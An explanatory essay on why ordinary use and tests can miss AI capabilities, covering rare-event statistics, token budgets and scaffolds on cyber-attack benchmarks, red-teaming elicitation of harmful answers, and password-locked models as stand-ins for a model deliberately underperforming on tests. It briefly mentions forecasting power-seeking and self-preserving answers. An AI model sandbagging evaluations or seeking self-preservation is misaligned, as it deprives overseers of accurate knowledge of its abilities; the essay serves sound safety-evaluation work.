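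## Why can thousands of ordinary conversations miss a capability?

A model's chance of completing a task can vary with the setup. Everyday experience reflects the average chance across the setups people typically use, but whether the model has the capability depends on its chance in the best feasible setup, which can be far higher. Suppose the model succeeds half the time in a setup used in one conversation in 10,000, and never succeeds in any other setup. Its average success rate is then one in 20,000, but anyone who copied the right setup would need about two tries.

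A confirmed success therefore proves that some setup works, while a failure shows only that one setup didn't work on one occasion. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that even professional tests can put only a lower bound on what a model can do, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the testers got the most out of it. In one of their examples, a new scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's success at exploiting a type of memory flaw from 5% to 71%. Everyday conversations can miss even more than careful tests.

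### What 10,000 uneventful conversations rule out

Suppose someone examines 10,000 conversations and finds no case of some dangerous event. If each conversation independently has a chance p of producing the event, the probability of seeing none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. That probability drops to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing at least one event would be more than 95%, so about 3 in 10,000 is the 95% upper bound. The same reasoning gives a bound of about 3/n after n trials without an event, which statisticians call the rule of three.

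A rate of 3 in 10,000 would produce 300,000 events in a billion similar conversations. The true number could also be zero, because 3 in 10,000 is only the highest rate reasonably consistent with the data.

Doctors have the same problem with clean records. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out only a death rate above about 3%.

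Even a very large sample of conversations can miss rare behaviours. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), replaying old conversations with a new model can detect only behaviours that occur at least about once in 200,000 messages. A behaviour that rare would still occur 5,000 times in a billion messages.

The calculation assumes that the conversations are independent. If 100 people each made the same request 100 times, the 10,000 conversations might provide little more information than 100 independent ones, and the bound would be closer to 3% than to 0.03%. The calculation also assumes that somebody would notice the event if it happened. If users recognise only one case in ten, the 0.03% bound rises to 0.3%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked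 for harm, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long.

The riskiest assumption is that future conversations will contain the same kind of request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get past any safeguard. Rewording often changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 model went from about one in a million to 19%. These models had been trained to refuse such requests, so the experiment mainly measures propensity rather than capability. But it shows that two people who think they have asked the same question may have had very different chances of getting a harmful answer.

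### How a 2% chance becomes 87%

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of completing a task each time it tries. Someone who tries five times has a 90% chance of seeing only failures, and will probably conclude that the model can't do it. Someone who tries 100 times has about an 87% chance of seeing at least one success. The general formula is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance of success on each attempt and k is the number of independent attempts.

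Sampling many answers helps only someone who can recognise a good one. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) states the formula for a "perfect verifier", a check that always separates right answers from wrong ones. An attacker who wants code that breaks into a program has something close to this, because they can run the code against a copy of the program. Without any check, an attacker with 100 answers, about two of them good, can only pick one at random, which gives the same 2% chance of success as a single attempt.

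The attempts must also be independent, and the chance must really be 2% for the task in question. Often the 2% is an average over many tasks of different difficulty. The same average can then give very different results for someone who makes 100 attempts at one task chosen at random:

| How the 2% average arises | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every task has a 2% chance | 87% |
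| One task in five has a 10% chance, the others none | 20% |
| One task in fifty always works, the others never | 2% |

Real tasks vary like this. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested small language models many times on each of 128 mathematics problems. On any single problem, success followed the simple formula. The average across all the problems approached 100% much more slowly, because the models had an extremely small chance of solving some of them. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) therefore estimates how much the chances vary between questions before predicting the results of repeated attempts, and warns against putting the average chance straight into the formula.

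Variation between tasks hinders an attacker less when any target will do. Even in the last row of the table, an attacker who tries 100 randomly chosen targets once each has an 87% chance of at least one success, compared with 2% for an attacker who needs to get into one particular system.

### When users never supply the tools

Suppose a model can break into a small computer network if it has a command line and several hours. In a chat about recipes, it has no network to attack and no means of attacking one. No break-in would happen whether or not the model had the ability, so even ten billion such chats would give no evidence either way. The n in the rule of three should count only conversations in which the event could have happened, so here n is zero.

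The word "never" is the weak point in this example. If one conversation in 100,000 includes the right tools and a suitable task, a sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. A billion conversations would include about 10,000 such conversations, so a company's records may hold relevant evidence that no individual user has seen. But old conversations are a poor guide to what a new model can do with new tools, and Williams and colleagues note that statistical corrections for rare events wouldn't solve this problem.

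Chat can also give indirect evidence. A model that repeatedly muddles the basics of computer networks is less likely to be good at breaking into them. But it is hard to know how much to trust this kind of inference. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that just barely fails at every part of a dangerous task might still learn what it lacks from material in its prompt.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

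The rule of three treats all failures alike. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to learn more from them. The researchers, most of whom worked at Anthropic, wanted to use a few hundred or a thousand queries to predict what would happen over a much larger number.

They started from what they call a query's elicitation probability. This is the chance that the model's reply to that exact query will show the behaviour in question, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. One reply shows only whether the behaviour occurred that time, but its probability could be one in a hundred or one in a trillion. Two queries that have not yet produced the behaviour may therefore have very different probabilities of doing so.

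Much of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of queries will probably include more extreme ones. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. A test with 1,000 queries gives a fair estimate of Q(100) and a rough estimate of Q(1,000), but a company that expects 100,000 queries needs to know Q(100,000).

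To estimate it, the researchers used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Under fairly general conditions, the highest value in a large sample follows one of three families of distributions. The researchers assume that their scores belong to the Gumbel family. If so, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in nearly a straight line once the score is high enough. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Converting the scores back into probabilities gives

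−log Q(n) = A × n⁻ᶜ

where A and c are positive constants that come from the fitted line. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore shrinks −log Q(n) by the same proportion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Q(100) is one in a million and Q(1,000) is one in 10,000. The power of ten has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third, Q(10,000) is about one in 460, Q(100,000) one in 60 and Q(1,000,000) one in 15. A developer who sent each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly have seen nothing.

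The researchers tested the method on ten dangerous chemicals and nine questions about biological agents. For each, a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 queries designed to draw out harmful information. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They ran the test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. Sampling thousands of replies to every query was impractical, so they mostly calculated the probability that the model would write one fixed sentence containing the information, or a keyword within that sentence.

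Across all these settings, the forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues report 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries rather than only the extreme ones, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates matter more than overestimates here because they give developers false confidence.

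The researchers also forecast the chance that at least one query in a large batch would produce the fixed sentence if the model answered each query once. The calculation is the same as for repeated attempts, except that each query has its own p. The chance for the whole batch could be high even when no single query was likely to produce the sentence. With 1,000 test queries and batches of up to 500,000, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

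In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the best query would produce the keyword more than half the time. It also forecast fairly accurately how often different system prompts would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, which is a matter of propensity.

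The forecasts depend on the test queries coming from the same distribution as later ones. But real attackers change their approach when something fails, and ordinary users find new things to do with a new model. The longest forecasts covered about three orders of magnitude, from 100 queries to 90,000, while public use runs to billions. Jones and colleagues think the forecast line could extend that far but haven't tested it. Because the line is fitted to only ten values, a few unusual test queries can change its slope.

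The paper also reveals less about capability than its subject might suggest. A keyword is not a working set of instructions, and a model could have learned much of the information from published books. The model's willingness to give the information probably varied more from query to query than its ability to provide it. The method is therefore better suited to predicting when refusals will fail than to discovering an unseen ability.

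Angell and colleagues later replaced the fixed sentence with a judge model that decides whether a reply is harmful. They first gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests and sampled 10,000 replies to each. Llama-3.1-8B's most predictable reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of its 10,000 sampled replies was harmful for 74%. To reduce the number of replies needed, the researchers altered the model's internal activity so that harmful replies became common, then gave each reply less weight the more the alteration had favoured it. This let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. The method requires access to the model's parameters, and they tried it only on single replies from models that don't reason before answering.

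Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate how often rare events occur using only prompts and replies. They break a rare event into a series of less rare steps. If one prompt in ten produces a long reply, and one in ten of those replies is very long, then one prompt in a hundred produces a very long reply. They used as few as 200 replies to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, would give extremely long replies. They stress that these estimates apply only to their artificial set of prompts, not to how often users would see the behaviour. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the 2025 forecasting method to agents and trains them so that a small set of tasks better predicts their worst results on a larger set.

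All of this makes it easier to find rare events among requests of a known kind, but a conversation about recipes still can't show whether the model can break into networks.

### When failures do count as evidence

If many capable people have seriously tried different ways to get a model to do something and all have failed, the model is less likely to be able to do it. Their failures are stronger evidence if the attempts would probably have succeeded with a model that had the ability.

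Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to have a capability or lack it. Ten thousand chats about recipes would leave that probability at 50%, because they don't test for the capability. If the tester instead runs experiments that would reveal the capability 80% of the time if it existed, and finds nothing, the probability that the model has it falls to about 17%. If a second tester with equally good methods also finds nothing, and their chance of missing the capability is independent of the first tester's, the probability falls to about 4%. But if the second tester reuses the first tester's scaffold, the second result adds little, because any fault in the scaffold would affect both results.

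Estimates of a risk also depend on earlier knowledge. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent, a substance that doctors give patients before a scan. The old agent caused serious reactions in about 15 patients in 10,000, and the first 167 patients to receive the new one had none. By the rule of three, the risk could be as high as 1.8%, about twelve times the old rate. When the statisticians included what doctors knew about the old agent, the upper limit fell to 0.11%. But they found that the result depended heavily on the starting assumptions, even when those were meant to be neutral.

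A tester can likewise start from what earlier models could do, but has to be more careful than the doctors. Companies release a new model largely because it can do things the old one couldn't, so the old model's failures are weaker evidence of what the new one can't do.

Barnett and Thiergart would accept part of this. They maintain that a model's failure on a test isn't strong evidence on its own that it lacks a capability, which is right when nobody knows how good the test was. For misuse, though, they agree that testers only have to find what an attacker could. Testers may have an advantage if they can use a version that doesn't refuse, or fine-tune the model for the task, while attackers can't. That could be enough to rule out misuse by amateurs, but perhaps not by a state with its own specialists. The advantage largely disappears if someone steals the model's parameters or the developer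 publishes them. It also doesn't settle the risk from a model acting on its own, because the model might use abilities that no human tester had managed to bring out.

A failed attempt is most informative when the tester gave the model everything the task requires, let it work long enough and had a reliable way to recognise success. Testers can check the setup by running it on a similar task that the model can already do, because a failure there suggests that the setup is at fault. Recording how close the model came is also useful. An agent that found the flaw in a program but made an error in the last line of its attack code came much closer to success than one that never found the flaw, but both would get the same pass-or-fail score.

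## How much more can a model do with more time, tools and better instructions?

Suppose a company's website crashes about once a day and nobody knows why. An employee describes the problem to a chatbot, which suggests several plausible causes but can't tell which is right, because it has only the description. With a better setup, the same model might find the cause without further training.

### What each addition does

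The employee can start by giving better instructions, which means pasting in the error messages, explaining what changed last week and asking the model to work through the possible causes before answering. A language model writes one token at a time and chooses each token based on all the text so far, so steps it writes down can support later steps. A model that has to answer immediately has no written steps to build on. Worked examples in the prompt also help by showing the model what kind of answer the user wants.

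Tools let the model check its guesses. With a command line, it can read the server's records, run the website's code and see whether it crashes. Tools also do some jobs more reliably than the model does, such as adding up long columns of numbers or searching a million lines of text for one error.

A scaffold is a program that lets a model work on a task over many steps. It sends the model the task, carries out the action given in the model's reply, adds the result to a running record and prompts the model for the next action. On a long task, the record eventually becomes too long for the model to process at once. Many scaffolds then replace the older part with a summary written by the model, a technique called context compaction. This lets the work continue, but the summary may leave out a detail that is needed later.

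The model's first repair may not work, but if the scaffold tests each repair, the model can see that the website still crashes and try something else. In one long attempt, the model can learn from its mistakes, but it may also stick with a wrong idea. Making several fresh attempts avoids that problem, but each starts without what the model learned in the others. Either way, someone or something has to recognise the repair that works.

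All of this uses tokens. If the repair takes 60 steps and the scaffold stops after 40, the attempt counts as a failure, even if all 40 steps were right. A larger token budget lets the model finish the repair using abilities it already has.

### What happens when the budget grows

The AI Security Institute (AISI) spent much of 2026 measuring how much the token budget affects a model's performance. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. They changed the usual way of testing by raising the token budget, using context compaction, and letting the model submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. They used the same simple scaffold for every model on the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, so the gains there didn't depend on task-specific engineering.

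| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget in the study | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
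| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because testers already give models generous budgets on these tasks, so the study less than doubled those budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%. The gains in the first two rows varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems.

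The other two benchmarks were in cybersecurity. One is a set of 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model must get into a small practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI had studied tasks of this kind earlier in the year with the AI security company Irregular. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have underestimated what the models could do.

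Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

Here b is the gain from one doubling. If b were 3 points, an invented number, going from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million would add about 13 points, because that is a little over four doublings. Adding another 13 would take a budget of a billion tokens. The relation can't hold forever, because no success rate can pass 100%, but it gives testers no obvious place to stop. Extra tokens are also cheap at first. A run with the 50-million-token limit cost AISI about $10 on average and never as much as $60. The expense comes from running many tasks several times each.

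Older models got less out of the extra tokens. They lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from a mistake, so a longer run mostly cost more money. AISI and Irregular found that models released from November 2025 onwards could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They couldn't say exactly how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the scaffold, although older models in the same type of scaffold gained less.

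A fixed token budget also cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI compared the fewest tokens that any agent had needed for each task with the time a skilled person would take. One-minute tasks took thousands of tokens, hour-long tasks took millions, and week-long tasks took billions. AISI's estimate of a model's time horizon therefore depends on the budget. The time horizon here is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, the estimated horizon on cyber tasks rose from about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours at 50 million.

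The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because it seems to exceed the length of any task the models attempted. When AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* described the suite, the longest task took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more. The direction of the effect is much better established than its size. Progress also appears faster at the larger budget, where AISI's trend in time horizons over the past year is about 60% steeper.

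### Why feedback matters

On HealthBench, a token budget more than 600 times the usual one barely improved scores. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work by running code, and help little when feedback is weak or missing. In this test the model had no tools, so it couldn't check its answers to medical questions that way.

McFadyen and colleagues tested the effect of feedback. In half the attempts, they told the model whether each answer was correct. In the other half, they said only that the answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, the chance to resubmit raised the success rate by 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro the difference was smaller, at 16.0 points against 12.7, and on TerminalBench and FrontierMath feedback made no statistically significant difference to eventual success. On the last three benchmarks the models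 could already run code, which probably gave them much of the information they needed.

Programmers and attackers can often get this kind of feedback by running their code. Someone asking an expert question usually doesn't have the answer key, so they would get less than the 25-point gain from the same model.

Even without feedback, the study's scoring was generous, because it counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was right. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, because models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

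The HealthBench result also doesn't settle how much the models can improve. Within one long attempt, the best answer soon stopped improving. But when McFadyen and colleagues split the same budget into ten fresh attempts, the chance of getting at least one answer above the study's median score rose from 50% to 78%. The models could sometimes write better answers than a single attempt produced, although a patient would still have needed a way to pick out the good one. The researchers say the plateau could also have occurred because the models lacked the knowledge, the scaffold didn't suit the task, or the AI grader missed real improvements.

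### The 32-step network

Capture-the-flag tasks mostly test one skill at a time. To test whether a model can combine skills, AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a limit of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the test needed no particular technical skill to get this gain.

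The 59% seems to be a relative increase, since raising Opus 4.6's 9.8 steps by 59% gives about 15.6, close to the average of 16 that AISI later reported for it. On those figures, 18 months of model improvements added about eight steps at the smaller budget, and using ten times as many tokens added another six.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and AISI ran it on the network ten times with a budget of 100 million tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of the ten runs. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven unfinished runs averaged about 18. A tester who ran it only once would have had a 70% chance of seeing it fail. No model AISI tested could complete the network with less than 30 million tokens, so a tester with a smaller budget than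 that would have seen every run fail. The model's results were still improving at 100 million tokens.

AISI then tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model). It completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs, compared with three of ten for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a network built around industrial equipment, in three of ten runs. The earlier version had failed to complete it. A test result can therefore go out of date even when the model's name stays the same.

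AISI now estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, up from 14 in its original paper. These networks had no active defenders, and each run began with the model already inside, so the scores measure how well a model can carry out a long attack on a weakly protected network.

A run of this length is inexpensive. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, and estimates $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open-weight models. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. These runs cost far less than generating 100 million new tokens would, presumably because an agent rereads its own record at every step and companies charge much less for text the model has already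 read.

By December 2026, AISI had a harder test. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives median times of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, at a cost of $168, and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, at $429. The five hours in the headline refers to a single run, which cost about $50.

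If AISI had stopped GPT-6 Astra after a full day, it would have recorded at least half of the successful runs as failures. But GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that some models lack the ability to do some tasks, even with time and tools.

### How these budgets compare with a chat

A question of 100 words and an answer of 400 come to fewer than 1,000 tokens, leaving aside any hidden reasoning. A longer conversation uses more tokens than its length suggests, because the model rereads everything at each turn. Anthropic found that a typical conversation that produces a blog post has 13 exchanges. If each exchange adds 600 tokens, the model reads and writes about 55,000 tokens in total. That is close to the usual budget for Humanity's Last Exam, and by AISI's estimates it is enough for tasks that take a person minutes rather than hours.

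A single run on The Last Ones can use as many tokens as 1,800 of these chats. Even if all 1,800 chats were about breaking into that network, they wouldn't give the same result, because each would start without the passwords, maps and failed ideas from the others unless the user copied them across. The user would also have to carry out every action and report what happened, which the scaffold does automatically during a run.

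In an earlier study by RAND, an American research institute, people attempted hacking tasks with AI assistance. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the participants generally struggled, that the uplift was not statistically significant, and that almost nobody completed the harder challenges. When RAND looked at AI agents as of April 2026, it concluded that they made hacking abilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. The models had also improved between the two studies, so the change from AI assistance to AI agents doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, someone who used AI to help a friend with the harder challenges in 2025 would have formed a low opinion of AI hacking that was badly out of date a year later.

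### Earlier estimates and what replaced them

Researchers tried to measure these gains long before agents could run for days. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed ways to improve a finished model, such as better prompts, tools, scaffolds and methods for choosing between several answers. To compare published results from different benchmarks, they estimated how much more computing power training would have needed to produce the same improvement. They called this the compute-equivalent gain.

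Researchers calculate the compute-equivalent gain of an improvement by adding it to a model trained with an amount of computing C and measuring the model's performance. They then estimate C′, the amount of training computing that a model without the improvement would need to perform equally well. The gain is C′/C.

Toolformer, for example, was a small language model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as many calculations to train (about 3.1 × 10²³, compared with 1.5 × 10²²). Matching GPT-3 would have meant a gain of about 20, so Toolformer's gain on those tests was more than 20. On translation, the tools brought no significant improvement, so the gain was about 1.

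Most of the methods that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had a gain above 5 on some benchmark. Asking a model to reason step by step had a gain of about 9 on several tests and required no training, though it could make each answer cost ten times as much. But a gain of 20 on arithmetic didn't make the model as good overall as one trained with 20 times as much computation. The researchers relied on other people's experiments, and when they checked step-by-step prompting on newer models, they found smaller gains. This measure doesn't work when the unaided model can't do the task at all, as with an agent that operates laboratory equipment.

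Developers have since built much of what Davidson and colleagues reviewed into ordinary models, which now reason before answering and often come with web search. AISI's curves have largely replaced the compute-equivalent gain. They show the same model's score at each token budget, so readers don't need to compare it with a hypothetical larger model.

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, designed Project Naptime, a framework that lets general-purpose language models search for flaws in software. On the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, it raised the best score on one group of tests from 0.05 to 1.00 and on a harder group from 0.24 to 0.76. The first improvement is twentyfold largely because the starting score was so low. Glazunov and Brand thought the tools still needed substantial progress before they could have a meaningful effect.

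A benchmark can't distinguish between models that all get perfect scores on it, and newer tests use real products. Irregular's FrontierCyber, for example, tests whether models can find unknown flaws in software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% and 17%. Neither model solved any in the top category.

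In reporting its 2024 experiments, METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI agents do long tasks, suggested that developers add a safety margin to test results to allow for gains that nobody has found yet. The developer would treat a model that tests close to a dangerous level as though it had already reached it, because later improvements could take it the rest of the way. Those improvements might come from the developer or, if someone steals the model's parameters, from outsiders. Davidson and colleagues had proposed a similar "safety buffer".

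To estimate how large the margin should be, METR gave versions of GPT-4 a mixed set of 195 tasks. In a simple scaffold, the base model succeeded 5% of the time, and the version OpenAI had trained further succeeded 30% of the time. METR then improved the prompts and tools and had a second model choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose to 38%, though this last increase could be due to chance. Two popular scaffolds built by other people did worse than METR's simplest one.

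METR took this as tentative evidence that outsiders can't easily make a well-trained model much more capable, though it expected there was still room for improvement. Its agents could use up to 500,000 tokens per task but stopped improving before they reached that limit. By 2026, models were still improving on AISI's cyber tasks with 100 times as many tokens, so a safety margin based on the 2024 results would have been too small.

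METR now tracks time horizons instead of percentage scores on a mixed set of tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the length of software task that each model is expected to complete 50% or 80% of the time. The safety margin is still needed, because a time horizon also depends on the setup and the budget.

### Has the gap narrowed?

Some researchers think a clever tester can now find less extra capability in a model than before. Developers use reinforcement learning on long tasks with tools, so new models have already been trained to plan, use a command line and recover from errors. Models in 2023 needed a scaffold to do those things, but new models do them in a simple loop.

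In software, there is good evidence that a more elaborate scaffold does not always help a model do more. METR (2026) compared its own scaffolds with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. One of METR's scaffolds does little more than let the model act, show it the result and repeat. Yet neither Claude Code with Opus 4.5 nor Codex with GPT-5 achieved a longer time horizon than METR's default setup.

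McFadyen and colleagues found signs of the same change. Newer models gained less from several fresh attempts on all five benchmarks where they tested this. On FrontierMath, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. On Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, newer models also tended to gain less from resubmitting, probably because they got more answers right the first time.

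But larger token budgets help newer models more than older ones. In one example from AISI, a recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when its budget was raised from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. The two findings are compatible because training seems to have taken over much of what scaffold designers used to do, including teaching models to make use of long runs, which ordinary testing budgets cut short. The most valuable form of elicitation has therefore become easier, since raising a token limit costs little and doesn't require the skill that building a good scaffold did.

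The case for a narrower gap is also weaker for abilities that reinforcement learning has had less chance to bring out, such as running a small business or planning a series of laboratory experiments. One way to guess at these abilities is to assume that, with enough work, somebody could get a model to do as well on untrained tasks as on trained ones. This gives a cautious upper estimate, but it depends on programming skill carrying over to very different work, and it can't rule out an unusual ability that nobody has thought to train or test.

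A more direct test would be to give last year's best model this year's best scaffold and a very large budget. If it caught up with the newest models, testers would have missed much of what it could do the first time. In software and hacking, the evidence so far suggests it wouldn't catch up completely. AISI found that newer models did better in the same network with the same budget, and GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy.

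## What does further training bring out that prompting does not?

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, unlike tools or longer runs. A fine-tuned model may respond to a plain request with a skill that the chat version rarely or never shows.

### Why the chat version can lack a skill that the model has

A base model learns to continue text by experts, beginners and people who are wrong. It can therefore write both good and bad answers to the same question, and small features of the prompt affect which it writes. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Those users had no way of knowing that better answers were available. After this initial training, chat training and refusals narrow the range of answers.

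The main form of fine-tuning besides reinforcement learning is supervised fine-tuning. People supply good answers, called demonstrations, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make such answers more likely.

Further training can bring out capabilities by changing very few of a model's parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, out of the billions a language model typically has, closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. So few parameters can't store much new knowledge, which means the training probably made existing knowledge easier to reach.

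### Locking a skill and trying to recover it

Testers normally can't tell how much of a model's ability they have missed. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding a skill they had already measured. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then fine-tuned each locked model without the password and measured how close its score came to the score with the password.

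The models had about 7 billion parameters, and the main tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice questions. On tasks with long answers, training on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter carries much less information than a worked solution. Putting worked examples in the prompt didn't help, even on mathematics, where the researchers hadn't trained the lock to resist them. A user who tried such a prompt would have concluded that the model was bad at mathematics.

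Recovery also carried over to problems that the demonstrations didn't cover. Training on one branch or difficulty level of mathematics restored performance on the others. When the researchers locked code and mathematics in the same model, demonstrations from one helped recover both, usually even when each subject had its own password. But demonstrations from a subject that wasn't locked did little, so a tester who fine-tunes a model on unrelated tasks could still miss a hidden skill.

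The method worked less well when the demonstrations were poor. Training on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, raised the locked models above Llama-7B's own level but often left them far below the target, regardless of the number of answers. The researchers point out that this weakens the evidence from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

Reinforcement learning works without demonstrations, but only if the model sometimes succeeds, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. It recovered most of the locked model's hidden coding skill when the model's poor answers were sometimes right. On mathematics, models locked to imitate a very weak model found few correct solutions and recovered much less. Models locked to produce random text recovered nothing. The need for occasional success matters most for skills beyond those of human experts,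 because people may be unable to demonstrate them well.

Natural gaps may be harder to close than these artificial ones. A password is a simple switch, and the researchers had usually trained the strong behaviour into the model shortly before hiding it, which may have left it unusually easy to recover. In a small experiment with simple functions, models locked from the start of their training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked afterwards. A model might also deliberately underperform during a test, and experiments like these help testers check whether their methods would recover its full abilities.

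### Comparing fine-tuning with other methods

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning with three methods that leave the model's parameters unchanged. In few-shot prompting, the tester includes several worked examples in the prompt. In prefilling, the tester writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. Activation steering alters the model's internal activity directly. The study tested these methods on ordinary password-locked models and on a tougher kind, whose training had disrupted both good answers and the internal activity behind them.

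On multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction, prompting recovered the hidden performance of both kinds of model, especially when the researchers combined techniques, but steering did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the skill from the tougher models. One likely reason is that a multiple-choice answer requires one correct letter, while a program requires hundreds of tokens that work together.

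Few-shot prompts worked better here than in the earlier study, so their success seems to depend on how the model was locked as well as on the technique. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning when testers have the access to do it, and combinations of prompts when they don't.

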